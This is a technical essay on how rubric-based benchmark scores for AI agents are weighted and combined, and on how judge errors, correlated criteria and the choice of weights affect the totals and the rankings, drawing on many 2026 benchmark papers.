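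### What a correlation can't show

A high correlation doesn't prove that two graders count the same fault twice. Some agents may be better at most things, or a general impression may have affected both the checks and the marks, since the same consultant recorded them.

In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026), by contrast, programs check the final answers and four model judges score the work separately. The judges gave runs with a correct final answer 72.2% on average and runs with a wrong one 45.8%, but the paper calls the overall association modest. The comparison with 0.80 is loose, because a single pass or fail contains less information than the share of 15 checks passed.

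A statistical model can separate the correlation due to overall quality from the correlation due to overlapping criteria. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) applies one to search results graded on five criteria. The raw correlations between criteria averaged 0.60 in absolute value, the same as in the consulting benchmark. After the model controlled for each document's overall quality, the average fell to 0.123, below the usual warning level of 0.2. Most of the correlation came from good documents meeting more of the criteria, so merging criteria because of the 0.60 would have discarded useful distinctions.

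Researchers call the influence of a general impression the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measures how strongly an essay's marks for different traits correlate after allowing for its overall quality. On one set of essays, the median for model judges was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters. On another set, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. If this carries over to consulting memos, replacing the expert with a model would weaken the halo effect but not remove it.

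### Whether influence is the right target

Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 0.2 to a safety criterion, such as "the memo contains no invented figures", and every system meets it. The criterion's effective weight and main effect are both zero, yet few clients would want to drop it.

Cresswell (1987), in *A more generally useful measure of the weight of examination components*, raises a similar objection. Measures based on variance suit norm-referenced examinations, in which a candidate's grade depends on their place among the others, but Cresswell doubts that they suit examinations with a fixed standard. A driving test, for example, has to include stopping at red lights even if every candidate stops, yet a measure based on variance would then give that item no weight. Cresswell proposes a measure based on the value of marks instead.

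The objection is right when systems are approved against a standard. A system that starts inventing figures will lose 0.2 from its total, whatever the other systems do, and the possibility of that loss is the reason for having the criterion. A criterion's influence also depends heavily on which systems are being compared. Suppose the rest of the score has a weight of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05 across ten systems, and is unrelated to safety. When all ten meet the safety criterion, it accounts for none of the variance in the total. If one fails, it accounts for 69%, even though safety is considered just as important as before.

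Readers of a ranking, though, need to know each component's influence. If a leaderboard gives safety a weight of 0.2 and every system passes the safety check, first place isn't evidence of better safety.

### How influence changes as systems improve

A yes-or-no criterion that a fraction p of systems meet has a variance of p(1 − p). The variance is highest, at 0.25, when half the systems meet the criterion, and falls to 0.0475 when 95% do and 0.0099 when 99% do. A criterion that no system meets therefore tends to gain influence once a few succeed, then lose it as most systems master the criterion. *FinReportBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial report writing, has items at both extremes, with average credit per item ranging from 0.0% to 99.9%.

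The effect on a total can be large. In the following example, the components are uncorrelated and their declared weights stay the same across two generations of systems. The judge's scores and the human marks each have a standard deviation of 0.10 in both generations, but the standard deviation of the checks falls from 0.20 to 0.03 because the newer systems pass nearly all of them.

| | Declared weight | Effective weight, older systems | Effective weight, newer systems |
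|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Model judge | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Human expert | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.26 |

The ranking of the older systems mostly reflects the checks, and the ranking of the newer ones mostly reflects the judge, although the leaderboard shows the same formula for both generations.

Researchers see this when they use rubric scores to train a model. *RARE* (2026) tracks a model that learns to write video scripts, eight at a time. As training went on, a growing share of the original criteria had given all eight scripts full credit at least once. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) reports that even though its method keeps rewriting the rubrics, every response got the same score in 24.5% of 32,653 groups of responses, usually because every response met every criterion.

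### Standardising, merging and reweighting

Standardising gives every component the same spread, which fixes the dean's problem with variances but not the one with correlations. The components have to be standardised before they are added. *GDPO* (2026), a paper on a training method, shows why with two pairs of responses. The total rewards are 0 and 1 in the first pair, and 0 and 2 in the second. Standardising these totals makes the two gaps identical, while standardising each reward before adding keeps the second gap twice as large as the first.

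Standardising works poorly on many rubric scores. If all systems pass a criterion, its standard deviation is zero and the standardised score is undefined. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that standardised scores are also fragile when rewards are binary, tied or skewed, or contain outliers, and replaces them with scores based partly on rank.

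Equalising influence can make a ranking less accurate. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied judges that give each criterion a continuous score for how confident they are that a response meets it. For each criterion, they calculated the gap between the average score of responses that really met it and the average score of those that didn't. When criteria have equal weights, one with a wider gap has more influence. They then used the correct answers to rescale the scores so that every gap was the same.

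In tests by Fan and colleagues with Mistral-7B as the judge, equalising the gaps reduced the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.30% to 70.26% on one dataset and from 14.87% to 12.39% on another. This is surprising, because the correct ranking depended only on the number of criteria met. It happened partly because a narrow gap often has to be stretched a long way, which also magnifies the judge's errors. The unequal gaps did still cause mistakes. The original scores ordered 99.00% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response, but only 86.44% when it favoured the worse one. Fan and colleagues got better results by limiting how far any one criterion could separate two responses.

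Merging overlapping criteria removes the double counting directly. If three criteria all depend on the fuel price, the author can combine them or put them under one branch of a tree and weight the branch. Criteria that fail together may be candidates for merging, and *FinReportBench* looks for them by grouping items that fail in the same reports. But someone still has to decide whether the client would care about meeting one criterion without the other. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a method that has a model write criteria from several roles and deletes only exact duplicates. The paper argues that a model asked to merge similar criteria may make biased choices, and that a criterion may be important if several roles ask for it. The second argument is good if the roles are independent, but that is doubtful when one model plays all of them.

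Reweighting can reduce the influence of correlated criteria without deleting any. Shen and colleagues first remove redundant criteria, then use "whitened" weights. This is equivalent to converting the criteria into uncorrelated scores of equal spread and adding those with equal weight. In the dean's second example, publications would get a weight of 0.39 and teaching and administration 0.30 each, which would make all three effective weights one third. The dean should want this only if teaching and administration partly measure the same thing. If they are separate duties that conscientious people tend to do well, the correction only lowers the value given to both.

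With GPT-4o as the judge, whitened weights picked the preferred response in 73.3% of 350 JudgeBench pairs, compared with 70.0% for equal weights and 72.4% for model-chosen weights. The lead over model-chosen weights is about three pairs. On a larger set of 10,200 human preferences, the figures were 73.7%, 71.2% and 72.6%, respectively, which is better evidence of a small gain.

Other schemes increase the weight of criteria that currently separate the responses. One of them, DIVA, makes each weight roughly proportional to the criterion's variance (*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, 2026). If 50%, 90% and 100% of responses meet three criteria, the weights are about 0.74, 0.26 and 0. A gentler baseline in *RuACT* (2026) multiplies each original weight by 1 + 4ηp(1 − p), where p is the share of responses that meet the criterion and η sets the strength of the adjustment. With η at 1,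 the multipliers for the same three criteria are 2, 1.36 and 1, so the criterion that every response meets keeps its original weight before any rescaling.

These schemes make sense in training, where a criterion that everyone meets gives the model nothing to learn from. In an evaluation, DIVA would remove nearly all the weight from a safety criterion just because current systems pass it, and the next system could then fail it with almost no effect on its score. It is usually better to merge real duplicates, keep the experts' weights and publish each component's influence beside them, as Paruolo and colleagues also suggest. For A, B and C, that would mean adding a column with the figures 0.61, 0.15 and 0.24.

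## How grading errors carry into the total

The spread in a component's scores gives it influence over the total, and part of that spread comes from grading mistakes. A judge may grade one system too generously, or grade the same work differently on a second reading, and the weighted average passes some of that error on to the total.

### Bias and random error

Suppose a sub-score xᵢ consists of the score the work deserves, tᵢ, plus two kinds of error:

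xᵢ = tᵢ + bᵢ + eᵢ

The bias bᵢ stays the same however often the grader marks the work. The random error eᵢ changes from one grading to the next, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σᵢ. Multiplying by the weights and adding up gives

bias of the total = Σ wᵢbᵢ

error variance of the total = Σ wᵢ²σᵢ² + 2 Σ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ,

where the last sum covers every pair of components and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between their random errors.

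If the judge overrates A by 0.05 and its weight is 0.3, A's total rises by 0.015, which is A's whole lead over B. A single check that wrongly passes A adds 0.05, more than three times the lead. If the judge overrates both systems by 0.05, both totals rise by 0.015 and A stays ahead. But B's total is then 0.730, so B would wrongly pass if the client had set the pass mark there.

Suppose random error has a standard deviation of 0.07 in the judge's score and 0.10 in the human mark. The checks have no random error because they give the same result every time. The error variance of a total is then 0.3² × 0.07² + 0.2² × 0.10² = 0.000841, a standard deviation of 0.029. If the errors on A and B are independent, the gap between their totals has a standard deviation of 0.041. Even if A's true lead is 0.015, B would come out ahead in about 36% of gradings. If the judge's and the expert's errors have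 a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same ambiguous passage misleads both, the standard deviation of each total rises from 0.029 to 0.036.

Mistakes that are equally likely in both directions can also cause bias. Suppose A really meets 12 of the judge's 20 criteria and B meets 15, and the judge gets a random 10% of verdicts wrong. On average, A gets credit for 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 8 = 11.6 criteria and B for 14. The gap between their judge scores shrinks from 0.15 to 0.12, because B has more met criteria to lose and fewer unmet ones to gain. This adds 0.009 to A's lead in the weighted total.

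### Errors that criteria share

More criteria reduce random error, but only the part that differs from one criterion to the next. If each of n equally weighted criteria has an error variance of σ², and the errors on any two have a correlation of ρ, the error variance of their average is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

A judge that gets 10% of verdicts wrong has an error standard deviation of 0.3 on each criterion. The table shows the standard deviation of the whole sub-score.

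| Number of criteria | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.134 | 0.180 |
| 20 | 0.067 | 0.147 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.137 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.134 |

With a correlation of 0.2, 20 criteria give about as much protection as four independent ones.

Errors are likely to be correlated when one model judges every criterion. If the judge misreads a table in the shipping memo, it may misgrade every criterion that depends on it. It may also be lenient throughout, for example by accepting points that the memo only hints at. Judging each criterion in a separate call doesn't remove the problem, because every call uses the same model and memo.

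Rao and Callison-Burch made separate calls, but their two judges still differed in a consistent direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave 2,793 pairs of verdicts on the three research agents' reports and disagreed on 600. In 452 of those (75%), Gemini 3 Flash passed a criterion that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed. If the disagreements had been random, each judge would have been more generous in about half of them.

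The difference between the judges also varied by system. Gemini 3 Flash's scores were higher by 0.151 for OpenAI's agent, 0.118 for Google's and 0.039 for xAI's. Changing the judge therefore increased the lead of OpenAI's agent over xAI's from 0.041 to 0.153. If the judge's score had a weight of 0.3, that change alone would widen the gap between their totals by 0.034, more than twice A's lead over B. Nobody checked the verdicts independently, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

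Grading the same work several times with the same judge averages out only the errors that vary between runs. Adding a judge from another model family helps to the extent that its errors differ from the first judge's.

### How much judges disagree

A mistake on a heavily weighted criterion changes the total more, so agreement between judges matters most on those criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. The last column is a rough calculation from their figures. It assumes that disagreements are independent, so each adds to the error variance in proportion to the square of the criterion's weight.

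| Criterion weight | Pairs of verdicts | Agreement | Kappa | Share of disagreements | Share of error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (nice to have) | 990 | 74.2% | 0.477 | 43% | 13% |
| 2 (supporting) | 1,422 | 80.9% | 0.566 | 45% | 54% |
| 3 (core finding) | 381 | 80.8% | 0.532 | 12% | 33% |

Agreement was lowest on the minor criteria, where disagreements affect the total least, but it was no higher on core findings than on supporting points. Core findings account for only 12% of the disagreements but about a third of the error variance, so a team with a limited budget for human checking should start with them.

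Agreement was also lowest for the best system. On core findings, kappa was 0.314 for Google's agent, which ranked first, and 0.644 for xAI's, which ranked last. Part of that gap arises because kappa falls when nearly all verdicts are the same. Raw agreement differed less, at 77.2% and 83.5%.

Model judges agree much more closely on narrower questions. *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) tested web-browsing agents on 423 questions, each with one short, unambiguous answer. A model judge compared each response with the reference answer, and using a different judge changed measured accuracy by at most 0.80 percentage points.

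*CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong et al., 2026) tested how much a judge's inconsistency affects a leaderboard. In each of its 600 tasks, an agent must handle false or outdated reports from other agents. Programs grade 35% of the required criteria. A model judge grades each of the others three times, and the majority verdict counts. The agent passes a task only if it meets every required criterion.

The three gradings agreed on all but 479 of 19,419 verdicts (2.5%). When Lai and colleagues reversed all 479 in the least favourable direction, no model's pass rate moved by more than 2.33 percentage points, and no model moved more than one place in the ranking. This is a severe test of random error, because in practice some of the reversals would cancel out. But it doesn't account for any mistakes the judge repeated in all three gradings, because the unanimous verdicts were left unchanged.

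Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 regraded the work and largely confirmed the verdicts, with a kappa of at least 0.90 and almost the same rankings. That is higher than the 0.53 Rao and Callison-Burch found on research reports, probably largely because the criteria here are tied to specific changes in specific files. No human checked the judge, so a mistake common to all three models would not appear in these figures.

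### An audit of undeserved credit

*OmniStepBench* describes a search for one kind of shared mistake, credit for work the agent never did. Of the benchmark's 9,218 runs, 4,096 involved a model judge. Fixed rules flagged 182 of these for having a positive score but little sign of work (for example, no file written). A second model from a different family then checked the full record of each flagged run and found that 143 of the scores were unsupported. The benchmark's developers set those scores to zero.

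In 86 of the 143 cases, the agent repeated the same steps until it ran out of room, and the judge still gave it credit. In 26, the judge mistook the reference answer in the rubric for the agent's own. For example, one agent reported that a table contained no anomalies, and the judge credited it with finding the two that the rubric listed. In another 20, the agent wrote what looked like a command, such as one to save a file, but never executed it.

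The audit removed only 3.5% of the judged runs' scores, but most of them came from one group. Open-weight models running on the developers' own hardware accounted for 124, and commercial models for 19. Given the number of judged tasks each group attempted, that is about 10% of the first group's judged runs and 0.7% of the second's. Without the audit, the judge's errors would have inflated the weaker group's scores, and more repeats with the same judge would probably have inflated them too.

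Experts independently scored 100 of the judged runs. The original judge's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.098, and the audited scores by 0.049. The audit seems to have helped a good deal, but it could only lower scores, so a run that deserved credit and got none would never have triggered its rules. These averages are also of absolute differences, so they don't show how much of the remaining error is bias.

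### When the rubric's wording changes the score

The judge's score can also depend on the rubric's wording. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, attribute part of the inconsistency to the judge reinterpreting the rubric each time, so that the meaning of a criterion or the boundary between two marks shifts with the wording, the order of the criteria or the output format. They measure this as how much scores disagree when the rubric's wording or order changes but its meaning does not.

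In Hong and colleagues' method, a model turns the rubric into a fixed checklist, which the judge uses for every piece of work. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence, which a program checks against the text where possible. A statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples then converts the results to the human scale. Hong and colleagues report that the scores were more stable under rewording than those of other methods.

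When GPT-4o judged student essays, its agreement with human scores rose from 0.44 with a single direct prompt to 0.71 with the new method, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large differences more. The comparison favours the new method because it used the 200 examples and the direct prompt did not, though Hong and colleagues report controls in which those examples alone did not explain the gain. Other methods did better when Llama models judged summaries.

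Keeping the checklist fixed makes the interpretation consistent, which is fairer to the systems, but if the checklist misstates a criterion, every piece of work gets the same wrong test. The human-scored examples are the only part of the method that can correct a judge that is too strict or too lenient overall.

### Automated checks make mistakes too

An automated check has no random error, so all its mistakes are bias. In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) studied 153 data-analysis tasks, each with one number as the answer. A program had to find the intended answer in the agent's output, which mixed code, intermediate results and commentary. A human reviewer read every transcript and found 72 correct answers.

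| Grader | Correct answers recognised | Agent's apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | 72 | 47% |
| Program that takes the last number | 19 | 12% |
| Program that looks for the passage answering the question | 62 | 41% |
| The same program, with a language model regrading its rejections | 70 | 46% |

None of the automated graders accepted a wrong answer, so all their errors lowered the score. At a weight of 0.5, the crudest program would take about 0.17 off the agent's total. An agent that always put its answer last would lose little or nothing, so a difference in style would look like a difference in ability on a leaderboard.

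Those results also depend on a follow-up message that asked the agent for a single number when its answer was missing or unclear. Without that message, the better program recognised only 17 of the 72 correct answers and the language model only 25. One person supplied all the human labels and had seen some of the automated grades, but comparing a single number left little room for opinion.

A wrong reference answer is worse than a faulty parser, because it can reward mistakes as well as punish correct work. If whoever wrote the shipping task had calculated the reference with the $400 placeholder, the checks would pass only the agents that made the same mistake. Human grading records can contain similar faults. In the chemistry answers that Rao and Callison-Burch used, 13 students had full marks on one question although the record showed every criterion as unmet, because the graders had marked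 those answers as a whole. A judge that correctly passed those criteria would appear to be wrong when compared with the record.

### Reliability and validity

The error formula suggests giving less weight to components with a lot of random error. Examination boards have long faced this choice with papers that combine multiple-choice questions and essays, since markers agree less about essays. A score's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from real differences in the work, and

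reliability of the total = 1 − (error variance of the total / variance of the total).

Suppose the automated checks have a reliability of 0.90 and a single expert's mark has a reliability of 0.50. The two scores have the same spread, a correlation of 0.3 and independent errors, and the client cares equally about the two qualities they measure. The last column shows how closely each total would follow what the client cares about, which is one measure of validity.

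| Weight of checks | Weight of expert's mark | Reliability | Correlation with what the client values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

With equal weights, the total is much less reliable than the automated checks alone. It is still a better guide to what the client wants, because the checks precisely measure one of the two qualities the client wants but miss much of the other.

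Giving the expert's mark a weight of 0.2 achieves almost all of the gain with hardly any loss of reliability, while a weight of 0.8 makes the total worse than the checks alone on both measures. The right weight depends on the correlation and on what the client values, but a noisy component should usually get less weight than its importance alone would suggest.

It may be better to improve the noisy component. The average of k independent marks, each with a reliability of r, has a reliability of

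kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

Averaging four experts' marks would raise the reliability of the human mark from 0.50 to 0.80. But if all four overrate attractive formatting, averaging will not remove that bias.

### An interval around the total

An evaluator can estimate the uncertainty of a benchmark score by resampling its tasks, a method called the bootstrap. For a benchmark of 100 tasks:

1. Draw 100 tasks at random from the benchmark, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
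2. Calculate A's and B's average totals on the drawn tasks, and the difference between them.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

When resampling tasks, the evaluator must keep both systems' results on each task together, because a hard task tends to lower both scores and subtracting one from the other removes that effect. If the tasks come in related groups, the evaluator should resample whole groups. Lai and colleagues built their 600 tasks from 20 scenarios and report resampling by scenario. Their margins of error are almost exactly what 600 unrelated tasks would give, so either the grouping made no difference or the calculation didn't account for it.

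Suppose the difference in score between A and B averages 0.015 over 100 tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.20 across tasks. The 95% interval runs from about −0.024 to 0.054, so the evaluator can't tell which system is better. Narrowing the interval to ±0.015 would require nearly 700 tasks.

The task scores already contain random grading error, so this interval includes it. Grading each piece of work several times shows how much of the uncertainty comes from the grader. In this example, removing the grading error of 0.041 entirely would reduce the standard deviation only from 0.20 to about 0.196, so money for repeated grading would be better spent on more tasks. A single memo has no tasks to resample, so repeated grading is the only way to measure random error. Rao and Callison-Burch's results suggest how unreliable a single task can be. Their two judges ranked the three agents in the same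 order overall, but agreed on the full order for only 15 of the 65 questions.

The interval doesn't account for errors that repeat across tasks, such as those caused by a lenient judge, a faulty parser or a misleading rubric. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Google's agent led OpenAI's by 0.073, with an interval from 0.027 to 0.117. With Gemini 3 Flash, the lead was 0.039, with an interval from −0.025 to 0.097. A reader who saw only the first result could reasonably conclude that Google's agent was better, but the second leaves the question open. The interval also doesn't account for uncertainty in the weights or for differences between the tasks and the client's work.

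To correct for the judge's bias, an evaluator can have experts apply the same criteria to a random sample of each system's work, then subtract the average difference between the judge's scores and theirs. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.15 from memo to memo and the judge's weight is 0.3, then with 50 memos from each system, the corrected gap between the totals still has a margin of error of about ±0.018. That is more than A's lead, and reducing the margin to 0.015 would take about 70 memos from each system.

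## How far scores and rankings move when the weights change

Even if experts removed every grading error, A's lead of 0.015 over B would depend on the weights. Arithmetic gives the exact change of weights that puts B ahead. For other pairs of systems, the same arithmetic proves that no change of weights can reverse the order.

### The point at which the order reverses

A's lead over B is Σ wᵢdᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight on component i and dᵢ is A's sub-score on that component minus B's. The values of d are 0.20 for the checks, −0.15 for the judge and −0.20 for the human mark. B ranks first when the lead is negative. Moving weight t from component j to component k changes the lead by t(d_k − d_j).

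| Weight moves from | To | Change in A's lead per 0.01 of weight | Shift that produces a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | Human mark | −0.0040 | 0.0375 |
| Checks | Judge | −0.0035 | 0.0429 |
| Judge | Human mark | −0.0005 | 0.3000 |

How the evaluator divides weight between the judge and the human mark hardly matters, because B leads on both by similar amounts. Producing a tie would require moving all of the judge's weight to the human mark. But moving only 0.0375 from the checks to the human mark also produces a tie, with weights of 0.4625, 0.3 and 0.2375 and both systems scoring 0.715. Any larger shift puts B ahead. Few experts could say with confidence that the checks deserve a weight of 0.50 rather than 0.46.

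For any pair, the fastest way to reverse the order is to take weight from the component on which the leader is furthest ahead and give it to the one on which the leader is furthest behind. The amount needed is

lead / (largest d − smallest d),

which is 0.015/0.40 here. (The first component must have that much weight to lose.)

A similar formula limits how far a single total can move. Because the weights always sum to 1, any weight that one component gains, another must lose. Half the sum of the absolute changes is therefore the amount of weight moved. The worst case is moving all of it between the system's highest and lowest sub-scores, so

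|change in S| ≤ ½ Σ |change in wᵢ| × (highest sub-score − lowest sub-score).

Changing the weights can move a system's total more when its sub-scores are further apart. System A's sub-scores run from 0.50 to 0.90, so moving 0.10 of weight from one component to another can change its total by at most 0.04. System B's run from 0.70 to 0.75, so the same move can change its total by at most 0.005.

If one system scores at least as well as another on every component and better on at least one, decision analysts say that it dominates the other. Every weighted difference wᵢdᵢ is then zero or positive, so no set of non-negative weights can put the other system ahead. The two tie only if every component on which they differ has zero weight. If each system leads on some component, the order depends on the weights, because putting all the weight on one component makes the system that leads on it win.

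### Four tests of increasing strength

The simplest test is to recalculate the ranking with a few other sets of weights, such as equal weights. This takes little work, but the result depends on which sets the evaluator tries. For example, A and B keep their order with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 but swap with equal weights.

A second test changes one weight at a time and keeps the others in their original ratio. This gives the weight for each component at which the ranking reverses.

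| Component | Published weight | B overtakes A when the weight is |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks | 0.5 | below 0.459 |
| Model judge | 0.3 | above 0.364 |
| Human expert | 0.2 | above 0.256 |

Reversal points are easy to publish, but they don't cover changes in two weights at once. With weights of 0.46, 0.30 and 0.24, each weight is on the side of its reversal point that favors A, but B leads by 0.001.

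In a third test, the evaluator draws thousands of random sets of weights and counts how often each system wins. The counts depend heavily on which weights the evaluator considers plausible. With three components, the evaluator can use geometry to calculate each system's exact share of wins, which the random draws only estimate.

| Weights allowed | Share in which A leads |
|---|---|
| Any non-negative weights that sum to 1 | 29% |
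| Each weight within 0.1 of the published one | 74% |
| Checks at least as heavy as the judge, and the judge at least as heavy as the human mark | 87% |

A critic of the benchmark could truthfully report the first figure, and its developer could truthfully report the third. The third seems the most relevant if the experts are sure of the components' order of importance but not of the exact weights. The first is based on the assumption that a weight of 0.9 on the human mark is as reasonable as the experts' own choice.

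In the strongest of the four tests, the evaluator varies the weights, the scaling and the combining rule together, then measures how much of the variation in the result each choice accounts for. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola proposed this test for country indices in 2005. For A and B, the evaluator can start with the weights from the two experts on the earlier panel (0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, 0.4, 0.3) and combine each set with two ways of scaling (fixed ends, or min-max scaling with system C included) and two combining rules.

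| Scaling and combining rule | A's lead with the first expert's weights | A's lead with the second expert's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ends, weighted average | 0.090 | −0.060 |
| Fixed ends, geometric mean | 0.073 | −0.078 |
| Min-max, weighted average | 0.120 | −0.240 |
| Min-max, geometric mean | 0.092 | −0.263 |

Each choice's share of the variance in the lead is its main effect, calculated in the same way as a component's main effect on the total. The choice of which expert's weights to use accounts for 79% of the variance, scaling for 8% and the combining rule for less than 1%. The other 13% comes almost entirely from the interaction between weights and scaling. Min-max scaling greatly increases B's lead under the second expert's weights but adds little to A's lead under the first's. Changing one choice at a time would miss part of this.

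The weights matter most in this example, since every row in a given column has the same winner. That is partly because the two experts disagree so much. If they had agreed more, scaling could easily have mattered most.

### Rankings that the sub-scores had already settled

Developers of AI benchmarks mostly use the first kind of test and usually find that the ranking is stable, often because the sub-scores made any other result impossible.

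Asthana and colleagues recalculated the strict totals of their consulting benchmark under four other weightings. Three lowered the weight of the checks from 0.5 to 0.40, 0.35 or 0.25, and the fourth gave each expert criterion its own weight. Every agent's total moved by less than 1.5 points out of 100, and o3 stayed ahead of Gemini and Claude.

Without the gate, this order was certain, because the three agents rank the same way on both the average share of checks passed and the average expert mark. With the gate, those averages don't determine the order, because the gate sets different responses to zero for different agents. The strict total is still a weighted sum of two averages, now calculated with those zeros included, so two of the published totals are enough to recover both averages for each agent.

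| | o3 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks, with gated responses counted as zero | 60.0 | 54.0 | 37.5 |
| Expert marks, with gated responses counted as zero | 62.9 | 51.1 | 39.6 |

The agents again rank in the same order in both rows, so no split of weight between the checks and the average expert mark could have changed the ranking. The totals barely moved because each agent's two averages differ by less than 3 points, so moving 0.25 of weight changes a total by about 0.7 at most. The test confirmed the arithmetic but gave no new evidence that equal weights were a good choice.

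Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026), in *StoreBench*, put agents in charge of a simulated online clothing shop for 30 to 45 days. The agent sets prices, orders stock, ships parcels and handles returns, while customers keep buying and suppliers sometimes fail. Its score is

S = 0.7 × business + 0.2 × reliability + 0.1 × continuity.

The business score measures growth in the shop's net assets. It is 0 for a scripted operator that attends but does nothing, and 1 for the best of several scripted operators. Reliability averages the rates of on-time shipping and properly handled returns, and continuity is the share of working periods the agent attended. Seven models each made three attempts at three versions of 11 scenarios, and experts with e-commerce experience ran the same shop.

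| | Business | Reliability | Total with weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Total with weights 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 | 0.748 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.668 | 0.720 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 0.629 | 0.689 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 | 0.655 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 | 0.619 |
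| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.387 | 0.471 |
| Human experts | 0.599 | 0.944 | 0.708 | 0.777 |

Every model scored 1.000 on continuity, so that component added 0.1 to each total and did not affect the ranking. Raghuvanshi and colleagues also tried a third weighting, business alone, and found that the top four models and the last one kept their places under all three. In 20 of the 21 pairs of models, one model is ahead on both business and reliability, so those pairs would have kept their order under any weighting that gave weight to at least one of those components.

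Multiplication can also protect a ranking. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive*, tested seven models on writing log statements, the lines of code that record what a program is doing. The score is

S = P × (w₀ + w_F × F + w_Q × Q).

P is the share of logging statements that the model puts in the right place. For those statements, F measures whether the model used the right logging tool, and Q averages the quality of the severity level, the text and the recorded variables. The published weights are 0.5 for P and 0.25 each for F and Q, and the three parts of Q count equally. Zhong and colleagues tried 32 alternatives for the weights of P, F and Q and 16 for the weights within Q, or 512 combinations. Gemini-3.1-Pro stayed first and Claude-Sonnet-4.6 second in all six programming languages under every combination.

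This test is less severe than it sounds because all 512 combinations leave P, the share of statements put in the right place, outside the brackets. On Java code, P was 82.3% for Gemini and 64.9% for Claude. The expression in brackets can't exceed 1, so Claude's score can't exceed 0.649. Gemini's lowest score for any part inside the brackets is 0.798, so its total can't fall below 0.823 × 0.798, or 0.657. No weights inside the brackets could therefore have put Claude ahead on Java. An evaluator would need a different formula to test the real design choice, which is how much placement should count.

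### Close pairs that change places

Rankings reverse when two systems have close totals and each leads on a different component. In *StoreBench*, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 0.042 higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on business and 0.080 lower on reliability, so GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes it once the reliability weight exceeds about 0.53 times the business weight. That ratio is 0.29 in the published weights, which put Gemini 3.8 Flash ahead, and 0.8 in the reliability-heavy alternative, which puts GPT-5.6 Sol ahead.

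The 512 combinations for log statements also produced one swap, between Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.4 on JavaScript and C#. On JavaScript, both put 38.9% of statements in the right place. Kimi did better on the logging tool and severity level, while GPT-5.4 did better on the variables, so their order depends on which of these counts more. Both have a published total of 0.358, and a buyer could reasonably treat them as equal under any of the schemes.

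First place can be just as uncertain. Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, measured whether a model reports neutrally when a user asks what experts think and takes a position when the user asks for its own view. They put 104 questions to eight models in five different phrasings. The score combines three measures:

- the increase in first-person wording, such as "I think", with a weight of 0.2
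- the increase in the share of sentences that take a position, with a weight of 0.5
- how far the meaning of the answer shifts between a neutral question and one about expert opinion, with a weight of 0.3

Liu and Ren then multiply the sum by a factor that rewards consistent positions. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.805, Claude-Sonnet-4.6 0.782 and Gemma-3-27B 0.781.

They used Kendall's tau to compare the published ranking with others. Tau is 1 when two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 when every pair is reversed. Eight models form 28 pairs, so each reversed pair lowers tau by 2/28. The table converts their results into numbers of reversed pairs. Where it lists three weights, they are in the order of the measures above.

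| Scoring rule | Pairs reversed, out of 28 | First place |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | DeepSeek |
| 0.10, 0.70, 0.20 | 1 | DeepSeek |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 1 | DeepSeek |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 2 | DeepSeek |
| Published weights without the consistency factor | 2 | DeepSeek |
| Position-taking sentences alone | 3 | Gemma |
| First-person wording alone | 5 | Gemma |
| Shift in meaning alone | 11 | DeepSeek |

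The tenth rule changed how Liu and Ren scale the third measure and reversed no pairs. The same four models filled the top four places under every rule that combines the measures. Liu and Ren conclude that this grouping is robust but that the order within the top three depends on the weights, so they decline to name a winner. Their conclusion is right, especially since the margins of error for those three models overlap.

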